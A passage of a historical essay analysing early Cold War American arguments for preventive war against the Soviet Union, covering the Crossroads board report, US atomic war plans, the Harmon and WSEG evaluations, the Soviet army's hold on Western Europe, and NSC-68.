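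The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory, supposedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once. If someone proposed doing it tomorrow, the story goes, he would ask "why not today?", and if they proposed a time later that day, he would ask for an earlier one. Blitz presents this as a real case of advocating preventive war, in contrast to Russell's, and von Neumann reportedly set no conditions that the Soviet Union could have met. The remark is the most extreme statement attributed to a well-known advocate, but it is also one of the worst documented. Blitz took it from a book by William Poundstone, who got it from a book by Steve Heims, who got it from an article in *Life* magazine published after von Neumann's death in February 1957. Blitz doesn't say when von Neumann made the remark or to whom.

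### Officers who called it defence

Officers who favoured striking first usually reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, and that the only safe course was therefore to destroy the bombers on the ground. General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force held this view before there was an atomic bomb. "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit," he said in an interview that Gentile dates to September 1943.

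After the war Anderson turned this into a doctrine. He was the main author of an official 1947 study of the air campaign against Japan. It ends with the advice that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" when it builds a force "intended for our eventual destruction", and that destroying that force before the enemy can use it is "defensive action and not aggression". Anderson taught similar ideas as commandant of the Air War College from 1947 until 1950, when the Air Force removed him for recommending preventive war in public.

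The doctrine redefines preventive war as self-defense. If arming counts as an attack, a state that strikes first is only responding, and it doesn't have to show that an enemy attack is close. The justification then depends on what the enemy intends to do with its weapons, which is hard to know. The Soviet Union could have used the same rule to cite American bombers as a threat and call an attack on their bases defensive.

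Other officers made similar arguments in the Air Force's professional journal. In 1947 Dale Smith proposed one-way bombing missions over the Soviet Union and concluded that "the best defense is the first offense in force". A year later Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wanted to "enlighten" the public so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack.

Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie was the bluntest of these officers. On 8 April 1948 he wrote a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board that, according to Gentile, strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. Ofstie also hinted that he would launch a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviets intended to use biological weapons. Unlike Russell, he was writing in secret to people who advised on naval policy.

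This group was smaller than some accounts suggest. Gentile defines preventive war as striking an enemy that appears to threaten an air attack, which includes much of what is better called preemption. Perkins counts the whole Pentagon as an advocate because it had secret plans for surprise atomic attacks, but planning how to fight a war is not the same as recommending that the country start one. The War Department also took the opposite view from Anderson's in its April 1947 article, saying that the Constitution, public opinion and the country's moral position prevented American leaders from launching a surprise attack. The department called this military disadvantage a sacrifice that Americans made for their democratic way of life. To compensate, it proposed allies, better intelligence, dispersed industry and forces ready to hit back at once.

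### The Crossroads report

A board appointed by the Joint Chiefs wanted to remove that disadvantage by changing the law. Its job was to evaluate Operation Crossroads, the two atomic tests of July 1946 against a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board, and Ofstie was a member. The Joint Chiefs had told the board to pay particular attention to strategy, so its instructions allowed it to go beyond damage to ships.

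The Joint Chiefs of Staff Evaluation Board held its last meeting on 24 June 1947. Parsons (1947) states in *Final Report of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Evaluation Board* that a copy of the board's report had gone to Truman's naval aide by 30 July. Historians often date the report to December because the best-known text comes from a Joint Chiefs paper of 29 December, *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947).

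The board argued that atomic bombs had given surprise "supreme value" because a weaker country that struck suddenly with enough of them could defeat a much stronger one. It concluded that the United States could no longer wait for the first blow. In the past, it wrote, a president could act before a declaration of war only after American lives and property had been lost. The board wanted Congress to write new definitions of aggression and "incipient attack", and to review them from time to time. When another country's behaviour met the definition, the president would have a duty to order an atomic attack after consulting the cabinet. Congress could publish these standing orders or keep them secret.

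Most of this is preemption, since the board mainly had in mind a country "readying" atomic weapons for use against the United States. But the board went further in one paragraph on processing and stockpiling fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium used to make bombs. It wrote that stockpiling by one country might not be an act of aggression, while stockpiling by another at another time might "call for swift action in the national defense". An attack on those grounds would have been preventive war, since a country with a stock of plutonium may be years from using a bomb and may never intend to use one.

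Applying the law would also have required intelligence that the United States did not have. The board knew this and asked for a far better intelligence service than the country had ever had, able to detect the production of fissionable material as well as preparations for an attack. The CIA's estimates dated the first Soviet bomb years later than it came, so a president who relied on them would not have known when the condition for striking had been met.

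The board also recommended that the Joint Chiefs support plans for guaranteeing international peace, and it said that only abolishing war could fully protect civilization. Its policy of striking first was meant for a world that had not abolished war.

The Joint Chiefs considered a censored version for publication and put brackets around the passages on striking first, which they described as basically political and therefore beyond their purview. They asked the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, to bring the passages to Truman for him to consider before deciding whether to publish them. They took no position on whether the board was right. Gentile infers that the Chiefs agreed Truman should consider changing national strategy, which is a stronger reading than their paper supports.

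The board recommended that a president be able to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack. Gentile also thinks that Forrestal was hedging when he used that odd word in telling Truman what the board wanted, but the word came from the recommendation itself. Like Anderson, the board preferred to describe a first strike as a response to something the enemy had already done.

In one passage, the board wanted enough bombs to overwhelm an enemy who "prepares an attack". Compton told the Chiefs on 18 December 1947 that, if Truman cut the paragraphs on striking first, "prepares an attack" should become "attacks", which would make the sentence describe ordinary retaliation. He also wrote that the board had achieved part of its purpose by bringing the passages to the president's attention, though its members unanimously believed that the public should see them too. One member, the chemical manufacturer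 Bradley Dewey, intended to speak out whatever happened to the report.

Officials in the State and Defense departments strongly objected to publishing the Crossroads report. According to the National Security Archive, they did not want atomic warfare discussed in detail in public, and publishing arguments for preventive war was diplomatically impossible. The question was still unsettled in January 1949, when a memorandum from the Research and Development Board (1949), a defence science body, suggested that a small committee prepare a new public statement instead. The memorandum advised against announcing the committee, in case someone vetoed its recommendations too and caused "a second embarrassing episode". The report stayed secret until 1975.

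## Could atomic bombing have defeated the Soviet Union?

The case for fighting the Soviet Union early, or for threatening to, depended on the United States being able to win with bearable losses. In the two-period model, that means a high p₁ and a low c₁. By 1947, according to Battle, the Air Force was suggesting that strikes on a few key points, including enemy centers of government, could win a war in days. The officers who wrote war plans for the Joint Chiefs were less hopeful, and two official studies in 1949 and 1950 gave them good reasons for doubt.

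### The war plans

Atomic bombing could win a war by wrecking the industry that supplied the Soviet armed forces, or by frightening the Soviet people and their leaders into giving up. In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs gave these aims equal weight, but Gentile finds that plans over the next five years mostly targeted industry.

The first plan, Pincher, dates from the spring and summer of 1946. It called for bombers to attack at once from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the Navy blockaded the Soviet Union and the United States mobilized for an invasion. The planners hoped the bombing might make the invasion unnecessary. They knew that atomic bombs were scarce, but didn't know how few there were. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes another joint plan from 1946 that required 196 bombs for 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had nine.

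Broiler, a 1947 war plan, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. The planners assumed a stock of at least 100 bombs, so the bombers would attack again if the first strikes didn't stop Soviet industry. The B-29 could not reach some of the targets and return, and Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions. The planners expected to lose Western Europe early in the war and did not think they could begin a major ground offensive for ten months.

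In 1948, Crankshaft chose similar targets, such as refineries, aircraft factories and submarine docks. It also considered abandoning industrial targets and trying to break the Soviet will to fight through a "massive attack" on the population. Gentile reports that the planners held back because they did not understand well enough how killing civilians would affect an enemy's will.

In May 1948 the Joint Chiefs approved an emergency plan called Halfmoon, and in January 1949 they replaced it with an updated version, Trojan. Trojan called for 133 bombs on 70 cities (Battle gives 147). The first 20 to 25 would fall on about the ninth day of the war, and Strategic Air Command expected the whole atomic attack to take about a month.

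Offtackle, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, raised the total to 220 bombs on 104 cities and called for more than 600 bombers. Even so, its planners expected a long war. Holloway compares the position they foresaw after the first Soviet offensives with that of 1942 and 1943. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union, and later fight their way back into Europe. The planners thought the return would take about two years to prepare and need some 41 American divisions.

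These plans assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war, so they are an imperfect guide to a war started by the United States. An American government that chose the date could have moved bombers and bombs to overseas bases beforehand and attacked on the first day instead of the ninth. General George Kenney, who commanded SAC until October 1948, worried in a letter quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine about how long it would take to launch the first atomic strike after a warning. He called the delay another argument for reconsidering the American attitude to preventive war. Surprise would probably have saved many bombers, but it would not have given the United States more bombs or better information about where the targets were.

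### A bomber force that was not ready

SAC could not have carried out most of these plans when the Joint Chiefs received them. It had few aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb, and its manpower was at half strength in 1947. Its crews had to find their targets using folders of old and often inaccurate information. American intelligence had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, so the Air Force relied heavily on interviews with men who had fought against the Soviets in the war. Battle describes much of their information as incomplete or outdated.

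*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) reports that every bomb in the 1948 stockpile took 39 people more than two days to assemble. At that rate, a single crew would have needed about seven weeks to prepare the 25 bombs for Trojan's opening strike. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs in the United States, so the Air Force would have had to fly them overseas in pieces. In the summer of 1948, many of the Air Force's cargo planes were supplying Berlin.

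Overseas bases were poor too. Planners wanted to send bombers to the Cairo-Suez area, but only one runway there was longer than 7,000 feet, and they were not sure even that one could handle a fully loaded B-29 with an atomic bomb.

General Curtis LeMay took over SAC in October 1948. He dismissed its senior officers and replaced most of them with men who had served with him in the Pacific. SAC improved slowly. During 1949 only 44 percent of its aircraft were ready for combat, and mechanics were taking stored B-29s apart to keep others flying. In an April 1950 briefing, SAC's director of operations told the Air Force's leaders that LeMay had asked him to point out the command's major deficiencies (Montgomery 1950, *Commanders Conference*).

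### The Harmon report

James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, did not believe that air power alone could win a war. In October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could deliver their bombs and what the bombing would do to the Soviet war effort. The Chiefs gave the second question to a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee reported on 12 May 1949, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues 1949).

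The committee examined only the first, mainly atomic phase of Trojan, and it was not asked to assess how likely the bombers were to deliver their bombs. It therefore assumed that SAC would deliver every planned bomb, with half landing within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. This assumption favored the bombers, since no large air campaign goes exactly as planned.

On that assumption, the committee estimated that Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 percent of its capacity. It had hoped to calculate the damage plant by plant, but it lacked current information on too many plants. Instead it studied seven industries closely and made a separate estimate from the area of Soviet cities that the bombs would destroy. Assuming that most industry lay in built-up areas, it estimated from the destroyed area that the bombs would severely damage 20 to 30 percent of industry. The final figure is higher because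 it also includes indirect effects, such as the deaths of skilled workers and shortages of parts from ruined factories. Harmon's committee warned that its calculations were only an indication on which to base a judgment.

The damage would have been very uneven:

| Soviet industry | Capacity the attack would severely damage |
|---|---|
| High-grade aviation gasoline | 70–95% |
| Aircraft engines | 65–80% |
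| Oil refining | 60–75% |
| Synthetic rubber | 50–60% |
| Aircraft assembly | 45–55% |
| Raw steel | 35–50% |
| Machine tools | 25–30% |
| Electric power | Negligible |

Fuel was the greatest weakness. Without aviation gasoline and engines, the Soviet air force would have had to cut back sharply. But the armed forces could at first fight from their stocks, which were of unknown size. The committee expected a loss of steel to matter mainly in the long run, and a shortage of rubber to become critical only in the second year. It concluded that the attack would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, though the army would grow weaker afterward.

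The committee also doubted that the damage would last. German factories had maintained production, and increased it for some essential goods, until Allied bombing became overwhelming in 1944. The Soviets were less efficient than the Germans at repairing complicated plants, but they had rebuilt bridges and railways at a speed that amazed American engineers. Keeping Soviet industry down would therefore require further bombing after the atomic attack.

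The bombing would kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the 70 cities and injure another 4 million, so almost one person in four would be killed or injured. Yet the committee did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose control. It thought the bombing would confirm what the government had told most Soviet citizens about foreign powers and "increase their will to fight". A minority might hope for liberation, but it would have little effect on the war unless its opportunities improved greatly.

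So the attack would probably neither cripple the Soviet war effort quickly nor break Soviet morale. Despite the report's findings, the officers still considered atomic bombing a very good way to begin a long war. They called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage rapidly, and thought that using it early would greatly reduce Allied casualties later.

The United States could have killed more than two million people to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and still left the Soviet atomic programme largely intact. Planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic plants, but the committee found too little confirmed information to justify assigning even one to a target. It also had no evidence that bombing the 70 cities would destroy any significant part of the programme. Allied armies might have reached the plants eventually, but only after the long war the planners expected.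 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three and a half months after the report.

An advocate could reply that the committee was too pessimistic. Battle notes that the Joint Strategic Survey Committee, which advised the Chiefs on strategy, thought the estimate of industrial damage was too low. The Chiefs generally accepted the report's conclusions, but they noted that the sudden shock would slow Soviet repairs, and they treated the findings on morale as informed opinion. Nobody could know how a dictatorship would hold up under atomic attack. Harmon's committee itself expected a psychological crisis, which the Allies could exploit if their armed forces and propagandists acted quickly. But under the war plans, Allied armies in Europe would be retreating in those same weeks.

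### Would the bombers get through?

The Air Force and the Navy disagreed about Forrestal's other question, whether SAC could deliver the bombs. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told the other Chiefs in December 1948 that SAC could carry out the attack as planned. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, thought Vandenberg was relying on assumptions about Soviet defenses that the known facts did not support. The two services were also competing for money under a tight budget, so each stood to gain from its own answer.

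In February 1950, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG), a new body meant to settle such disputes by scientific analysis, reported on Offtackle, the latest plan. It knew so little about Soviet air defenses that it had to assume a weaker and a stronger version, and it was not sure that the real defenses fell between the two.

WSEG estimated that 70 to 85 percent of the aircraft carrying atomic bombs would drop them in the target areas. But SAC would lose about half its bombers by day and about a third by night. Even this result depended on first fixing several problems, including shortages of bases in Britain and of fuel where the bombers would operate. The later conventional bombing was not feasible. SAC could support only a third of the sorties that Offtackle required, according to Battle. Without those raids, the Soviets would have had a better chance to rebuild.

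If WSEG's delivery rate had applied to Trojan a year earlier, only 93 to 113 of its 133 bombs would have reached their target areas. The Harmon report roughly estimates that if three-quarters of the bombs arrived, the attack would do at least medium damage to about 15 percent of the Soviet urban area, compared with 20 percent if they all did. At WSEG's rate, 154 to 187 of Offtackle's 220 bombs would have arrived, more than Harmon's committee had assumed for Trojan. A growing stockpile could therefore make up for heavy losses on the way to the targets, but by the time Offtackle was ready the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

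### How long did the opening last?

The United States had few atomic bombs until shortly before the Soviet Union could begin to retaliate. The requirements of the Trojan war plan help show how little time the United States had to attack with enough bombs before then.

In June 1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, too few for Trojan. By the end of the year, according to Njolstad, it had roughly 100. The Joint Chiefs calculated in January 1949 that this stock and two months of wartime production would be enough for the plan. The United States would therefore have had all 133 bombs the plan required by about the spring of 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August, so for about half a year the United States had both a monopoly and enough bombs for Trojan. Nobody in Washington knew that this period would be so short, and Harmon's committee did not expect the attack to make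 the Soviet Union surrender.

The mismatch was partly a choice. Truman held down military spending in the late 1940s, and a government that meant to exploit the monopoly could have spent more on bombers and bases from the start. Instead, the largest increases came after the monopoly had ended. Truman ordered increases in the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons in the autumn of 1949, October 1950, and January 1952. The Soviet bomb was one of the main reasons the United States built the arsenal that earlier advocates of preventive war would have needed.

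### Was 1950 to 1953 a better time?

There is a serious argument that the United States had its best chance of winning a preventive war after its atomic monopoly ended, because a single test did not give the Soviet Union the means to fight an atomic war. In 1952 the United States had hundreds of bombs, and the Soviet Union had about 50. Some American bombs now had a yield of 200 kilotons, compared with about 20 for the older type. The area a bomb's blast destroys grows roughly as its yield to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb ten times as powerful destroys between four and five times the area. The 133 bombs in the Trojan plan are therefore a poor guide to what the 1952 arsenal could do.

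Njolstad writes that after the Soviet test, American planners also made destroying the Soviet forces that could deliver nuclear weapons the first task of an atomic offensive, ahead of bombing industry or troops advancing on Western Europe. If the bombers had succeeded in this blunting attack, the Soviet Union might have had very little left to retaliate with.

Some officers thought such an opening would soon close. In April 1950, Air Force intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,200 bombers similar to the B-29 by July 1952. Kenney (1950) wrote to Vandenberg that the forecast was too low and that there could easily be 1,500. But the Soviet Union had far more bombers than atomic bombs, and a bomber without an atomic bomb was much less of a threat to American cities.

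The United States could have done far more damage in 1952 than in 1948, which is the best military case for a preventive war in the whole period. But American and allied losses could still have been heavy. If SAC had destroyed nine-tenths of 50 Soviet bombs, five would have survived, and Soviet aircraft could reach Britain much more easily than the United States. To do even that well, SAC needed to know where the Soviets kept their bombs, and in 1949 American intelligence had not known enough to target Soviet atomic plants.

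SAC was also still replacing its bombers. The Soviet MiG-15 jet fighter proved very effective against the B-29 in Korea, and SAC did not receive its first jet bomber, the B-47, until 1951. Battle describes SAC as a highly capable force by 1954. By then the Soviet arsenal was about three times as large as in 1952.

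## Did the Soviet army in Europe deter an American first strike?

Even a successful atomic attack on Soviet cities would have left the Soviet army able to occupy Western Europe. The Harmon report reached that conclusion in 1949, and the officers who wrote the war plans assumed it too. If the United States had started a war to preserve its nuclear lead, its allies would have been among the first to suffer. The threat to Western Europe therefore gave the United States a reason not to attack, even before the Soviet Union had any atomic bombs.

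Liberation would have brought further losses. The Allies would have had to fight their way across France and Germany again, in campaigns Holloway likens to those of 1944 and 1945. Until they were liberated, the occupied countries' factories and railways would have served the Soviet army, giving the Americans reason to bomb them, as Russell had predicted in 1947. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NATO's supreme commander in Europe had 80 atomic weapons assigned to him by early 1952. Using them against an army already in West Germany or France would have killed many of the people he was supposed to defend.

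In the two-period model, the threat to Western Europe raises c₁, the expected losses from fighting now. In case (a), c₁ has to double before waiting becomes the better choice, so the threat would deter an American government that thought losing its allies was worse than all its other expected losses combined. NSC-68 gave a similar reason against striking first, that the Soviet Union could still dominate most of Eurasia afterward.

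An advocate of early war could reply that the Soviet army would also take Western Europe in a later war, and that by then the Soviet Union would have atomic bombs. Russell had made roughly this argument. The danger to Europe was a reason to wait only for people who thought waiting might keep Europe safe.

### How strong was the Soviet army?

American estimates of the ground forces were very lopsided. The officers who drew up Pincher in 1946 expected 113 Soviet divisions, and 84 more from Soviet satellites, to face 17 Western ones. In February 1950 the Joint Chiefs put the whole Soviet army at 175 divisions. Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, a doctoral thesis, gives their breakdown by region:

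| Region | Soviet divisions, Joint Chiefs' estimate |
|---|---|
| Soviet-occupied Europe | 35 |
| Western frontier of the Soviet Union | 49 |
| West-central Soviet Union | 20 |
| Caucasus | 21 |
| Central Asia | 19 |
| Far East | 31 |
| Total | 175 |

The Joint Chiefs thought the Soviet Union could have 320 divisions within 30 days of mobilization. Western Europe had 11 in the summer of 1950. One of them was American, and its main job was keeping order in occupied Germany. The British forces there relied almost entirely on German civilians for transport. The Western countries had more than 120 divisions in the spring of 1940, and Germany still beat them. The British commander Bernard Montgomery called the defense of Western Europe a "facade".

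The United States could not easily have matched the Soviet army in Europe before striking first. It had only 14 active army divisions worldwide. Even if it had moved all of them to Europe, the West would have had 24 divisions against the 35 already in Soviet-occupied Europe and another 69 behind them in the western Soviet Union. The move would also have warned Moscow that an attack might be coming.

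Some historians have since argued that 175 divisions were much less formidable than they sounded. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, later claimed that only a third of the divisions had been close to ready for battle, while another third were partly organized and the rest were little more than shells. A Soviet division also had only about 10,000 men, half as many as a British one. Ojserkis, citing Matthew Evangelista's 1982 article *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised*, writes that Soviet soldiers spent much of their time shipping captured equipment home, clearing mines and rebuilding factories and farms.

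Ojserkis still thinks the Soviet army was strong enough to conquer Western Europe. A third of 175 divisions is still 58, and the readiest ones may well have been those in central Europe. The salvage and rebuilding work mattered less after 1946, and the Western troops in Germany had occupation duties of their own. Even after halving the Soviet figures to allow for smaller divisions, he estimates that the Soviets had 2.5 to 8 times the manpower of the Western armies in Europe.

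That advantage depends on counting troops who were still inside the Soviet Union. If a Soviet division was worth half a Western one, the 35 in occupied Europe equaled 17 or 18 Western divisions, about 1.6 times the 11 the West had. Counting men instead of divisions makes the gap look even smaller. By Evangelista's figures, the Western countries had as many as 800,000 troops on the Continent in 1947 and 1948, though most were conscripts without the tanks or aircraft for a major war. The Soviets would have needed reinforcements from home to be sure of overwhelming Western Europe.

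The Soviets organized their postwar army so that it could expand quickly. David Isby, in the Naval Historical Center's *Stalin's Cold War Military Machine* (1991), writes that they went from 590 divisions in 1945 to 158 in 1948. They shrank many divisions into regiments of other divisions, and these regiments could expand back into divisions on mobilization. They also kept 29 divisions at high readiness in the occupied countries. A 1946 US Army study projected that in 1948 the Soviets could have 84 divisions facing Europe after five days of mobilization and 270 after 30 days. Those numbers may be too high, but American planners in 1948 expected to need about ten months before they could land an army in Europe.

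The count of 175 divisions has held up better than the assumption that they were mostly full. Garthoff calls the number "probably sound" in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. But American analysts had assumed that the average division had 70 percent of its men, and they found after 1960 that the true level was about half that. The Soviet armed forces had grown and shrunk again by then, so the finding may not apply to 1950. The divisions in East Germany were fuller than most.

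In *Laying the Foundations*, a RAND Corporation study, Kugler (1990) thinks that in 1949 the Soviets would almost certainly have reached the English Channel within a few days. That seems too confident if many of their divisions were half empty. Western planners at the time estimated that Soviet tanks would take up to six weeks to reach the Pyrenees. The later research makes a sudden dash across Europe seem less likely, but gives little reason to think the West could have held out until American reinforcements arrived.

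### What did Washington believe?

The Soviet army deterred American leaders because they believed it was strong, and it could do so even if its divisions were half empty. Nearly everyone in Washington who studied the question thought the Soviets could conquer Western Europe. In April 1949, intelligence officers at the American embassy in Moscow wrote that the Soviet army could probably overrun the whole Continent except Spain and Portugal. They thought poor supply might make this territory hard to hold, but that the Soviets were quickly improving their supply lines.

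Most of these officials also doubted that the Soviets would attack. The Joint Chiefs wrote in February 1950 that it was "improbable" that Moscow would deliberately do anything that led to open war. Together, these beliefs were a strong argument against striking first, because they implied that Western Europe was fairly safe in peacetime and that an American attack would probably cause the Soviet conquest the United States was trying to prevent.

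If Khrushchev was right about his empty divisions, the Americans overestimated the harm a war would do to their allies, and this mistake helped to keep the peace. They would have discovered it only by attacking.

The Soviet army made a preventive war look worse to anyone who considered one, but it is harder to tell how much this influenced Truman. The war planners who expected to lose Western Europe were writing about a war that the Soviets would start, and NSC-68 raised several objections to a first strike besides the danger to Europe. Truman could have refused for other reasons even if the Soviet army had been much weaker.

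### Why did the allies' consent matter?

The United States also needed its allies' airfields. The B-29 and the similar B-50 could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return, and refueling in the air was not yet practical. Under the Trojan plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these bombers would have taken off from bases around the Soviet Union, while the much larger B-36 attacked from American bases. The Pincher planners had already chosen Britain as the main base for the counterattack.

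A president who wanted to start the war from British soil would have had to ask the British government for permission, and risk a refusal or a leak, or else attack without asking. Attacking without asking would have made Britain a target in a war it had not agreed to, and the United States might have lost its most important ally on the first day. Getting permission would have been less of a problem if the Soviets had attacked first, since Britain would then have been fighting for its survival.

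British leaders had good reason to fear that the Soviets would hit their country first. The Joint Chiefs listed an air campaign against the British Isles, along with the invasion of Western Europe, among the operations the Soviets could begin at once. The Soviet Tu-4 bomber, a copy of the B-29, was in mass production by 1948. The Chiefs thought it could reach North America only on one-way missions, but Britain was much closer. The American bases in Britain gave the Soviets another reason to attack, and Ojserkis mentions Soviet plans to sabotage such bases if war came.

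Allied governments objected even to the suggestion that the United States might use the bomb in Asia. On 30 November 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, Truman gave a reporter the impression that General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, might decide whether to use it there. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington on 4 December. Holloway writes that Attlee wanted assurance that Truman was not actively considering using the bomb and would keep the decision in his own hands. The other NATO allies also strongly opposed using it.

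Attlee's visit is better evidence of how alarmed the British were than of how much power they had, because Truman was not seriously considering using the bomb in Korea and Attlee did not have to stop him. But a government that reacted this way to a remark about Korea would probably have objected much more strongly to bombing Moscow from British airfields.

The British did want American protection. As leader of the opposition, Churchill said in 1948 and again in 1950 that only the American stock of atomic bombs could prevent the communist subjugation of Western Europe. The British welcomed the American bombers because they might prevent a war, but did not want them used to start one.

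### Did Stalin keep his army in Europe for this purpose?

Isby writes that Stalin kept enough forces to hold Europe hostage effectively. The evidence is mixed on whether he did so to protect the Soviet Union until it had a bomb of its own.

The available evidence on Soviet war planning in 1950 fits the idea fairly well. Holloway stresses that this evidence is fragmentary, but he thinks the Soviets expected to survive an American atomic offensive while their armies pushed the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. They were also reorganizing their ground and air forces for large offensives. American and Soviet planners therefore expected much the same war, and an American government that attacked would have had good reason to expect the Soviet army to march west.

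But Stalin made his deepest cuts to the army while he had no bomb, when he should have most needed to hold Western Europe hostage. By 1948 he had sent home more than eight and a half million men, leaving fewer than three million. As Isby describes it, the 1946 plan for the Soviet forces in Germany was to stop an Allied invasion while reinforcements came from the Soviet Union. The Soviets seem to have focused more on attacking after 1948, when they brought two armies in Germany back up to strength. By then Stalin had quarreled with Yugoslavia and was blockading Berlin.

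The 1946 plan is weaker evidence of a defensive policy than it looks. The Soviet government published it in 1989, when it was trying to convince the world that its military doctrine was defensive, and Isby points out that an army can begin by defending and then counterattack. Garthoff suggests that such plans may show only that Moscow expected a war in Europe to begin with a Western attack. Stalin would have wanted a hostage in exactly that situation, so the plan does not rule out the hostage idea. Stalin also needed troops in Eastern Europe to consolidate communist rule there, and would have kept many of them in place whatever weapons the Americans had.

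Stalin may also have been less afraid of an American attack than his position suggested. According to a 1995 Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, the Soviets knew from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them in the Manhattan Project, that the United States had only a handful of bombs after the war. The summary describes Stalin's aim as breaking the American nuclear monopoly and, until then, keeping the United States from gaining politically by it. A large army near the Rhine helped with this by making any American threat to start a war harder to believe. The army could have had that effect even if Stalin kept it there mainly to control Eastern Europe.

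Stalin's wider policy worked less well. Wolfe (1968) concludes in *Soviet Power and Europe* that Stalin's efforts to divide the West and reduce the Soviet nuclear disadvantage only consolidated NATO.

### Did interest in preventive war grow as NATO rearmed?

If fear for Western Europe held the United States back, interest in preventive war should have increased as the allies became better able to defend themselves. NATO did become much stronger after the Korean War began. Kugler counts 6 divisions, 600 tanks and 600 aircraft in Central Europe in 1948, and 16 divisions, 1,650 tanks and 1,300 aircraft in 1953.

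The Soviets were growing stronger too. Their armed forces increased from fewer than 4 million men in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952 and 1953, according to Garthoff, and American intelligence missed much of the increase. NATO's commanders wanted 30 divisions even for a strategy that relied on nuclear weapons, and 50 to 60 for a strong conventional defense. Kugler thinks the Soviets could probably have crossed the Rhine even in 1959, though with more difficulty and heavier losses than ten years earlier.

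Longer-range bombers did not end American dependence on allies either. In 1949 the B-36 could already attack from American bases, but the B-29s and B-50s in the same war plan still needed foreign ones. As the Soviet atomic stockpile grew, Western Europe had to fear atomic bombing as well as occupation. The threat to the allies therefore changed, but it probably did not shrink.

The timing of public calls for preventive war also counts against this explanation. General Anderson made his in 1950, when Western Europe was still nearly defenseless. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the year before, and the North Korean invasion of South Korea in June 1950 had changed what many Americans believed about Soviet intentions. In November the CIA and the other intelligence agencies warned of a "grave danger of war", and in December they could not rule out that Moscow had already decided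 on war. Stuart Symington, who chaired the National Security Resources Board, asked Truman in January 1951 who could still doubt that the Soviets would attack when they were ready.

People who believed this had less reason to hold back for Europe's sake, because they no longer thought peace would protect it. But the alarm eased while NATO was still building up. In January 1952 the intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would deliberately start a global war that year. Officials studied preventive war again in 1953, under Eisenhower, when NATO had many more divisions. The stronger defense of Europe may have made the idea a little easier to consider, but the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which had more than doubled in a year, explains the renewed interest at least as well.

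## What did NSC-68 say about war, and why did it name 1954?

The Truman administration set out its case against preventive war in a few paragraphs of *NSC 68*, a National Security Council paper of April 1950 written mainly to justify more defense spending. *NSC 68* held that the American lead was shrinking, that by 1954 the Soviet Union could seriously damage the United States, and that Moscow would break any agreement it could safely break. In the two-period model, those beliefs come close to case (a), in which the leading state should fight, but *NSC 68* recommended rearmament instead.

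### Who wrote it?

On 31 January 1950, the day he approved research on the hydrogen bomb, Truman ordered the review that produced NSC-68. He told the secretaries of state and defense to reexamine American objectives and war plans in light of the Soviet fission bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had objected that the government had not worked out a strategy for a world with such weapons. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, recalled in 1975 that he had written the review into the decision paper to satisfy Lilienthal (McKinzie, *Oral History Interview with Paul H. Nitze*, 1990).

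Nitze chaired the drafting group. According to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Poole, 1998), the group included four members of his staff, two Defense Department officials, and Major General Truman Landon of the Air Force, who came from the Joint Chiefs' strategy committee. They worked for six weeks and consulted several outsiders, including Conant and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

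Louis Johnson, who had replaced Forrestal as secretary of defense, had promised Truman that he would hold the military budget to about $13 billion. On 22 March, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Nitze tried to brief Johnson on the draft. He called it a conspiracy against his budget and walked out. He signed the paper only after the Joint Chiefs and the civilian heads of the services had endorsed it, and it went to Truman on 7 April.

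NSC-68 did not estimate the cost of its program. Nitze explained in 1953 that he had about $50 billion a year in mind, and that nobody would have agreed to the paper if it had included such a figure (Wilson, *NSC-68*, in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*). He also wanted Truman to publish most of it, to win over Congress and the public. Acheson later wrote that the aim had been to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top officials (*Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The drafters may have believed what they wrote about 1954, but they were also arguing for funding, which is a reason to check their arithmetic.

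### Four courses

The drafters compared four policies: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength.

NSC-68 predicted that the United States would grow stronger in absolute terms but weaker relative to the Soviet Union if it carried on as before. The country had too few conventional forces to stop a small Soviet advance with a small response, so each time it would have to choose between general war and doing almost nothing. NSC-68 warned of a gradual retreat, "until we discover one day that we have sacrificed positions of vital interest." In the model, this coerced decline is what makes v₂ small.

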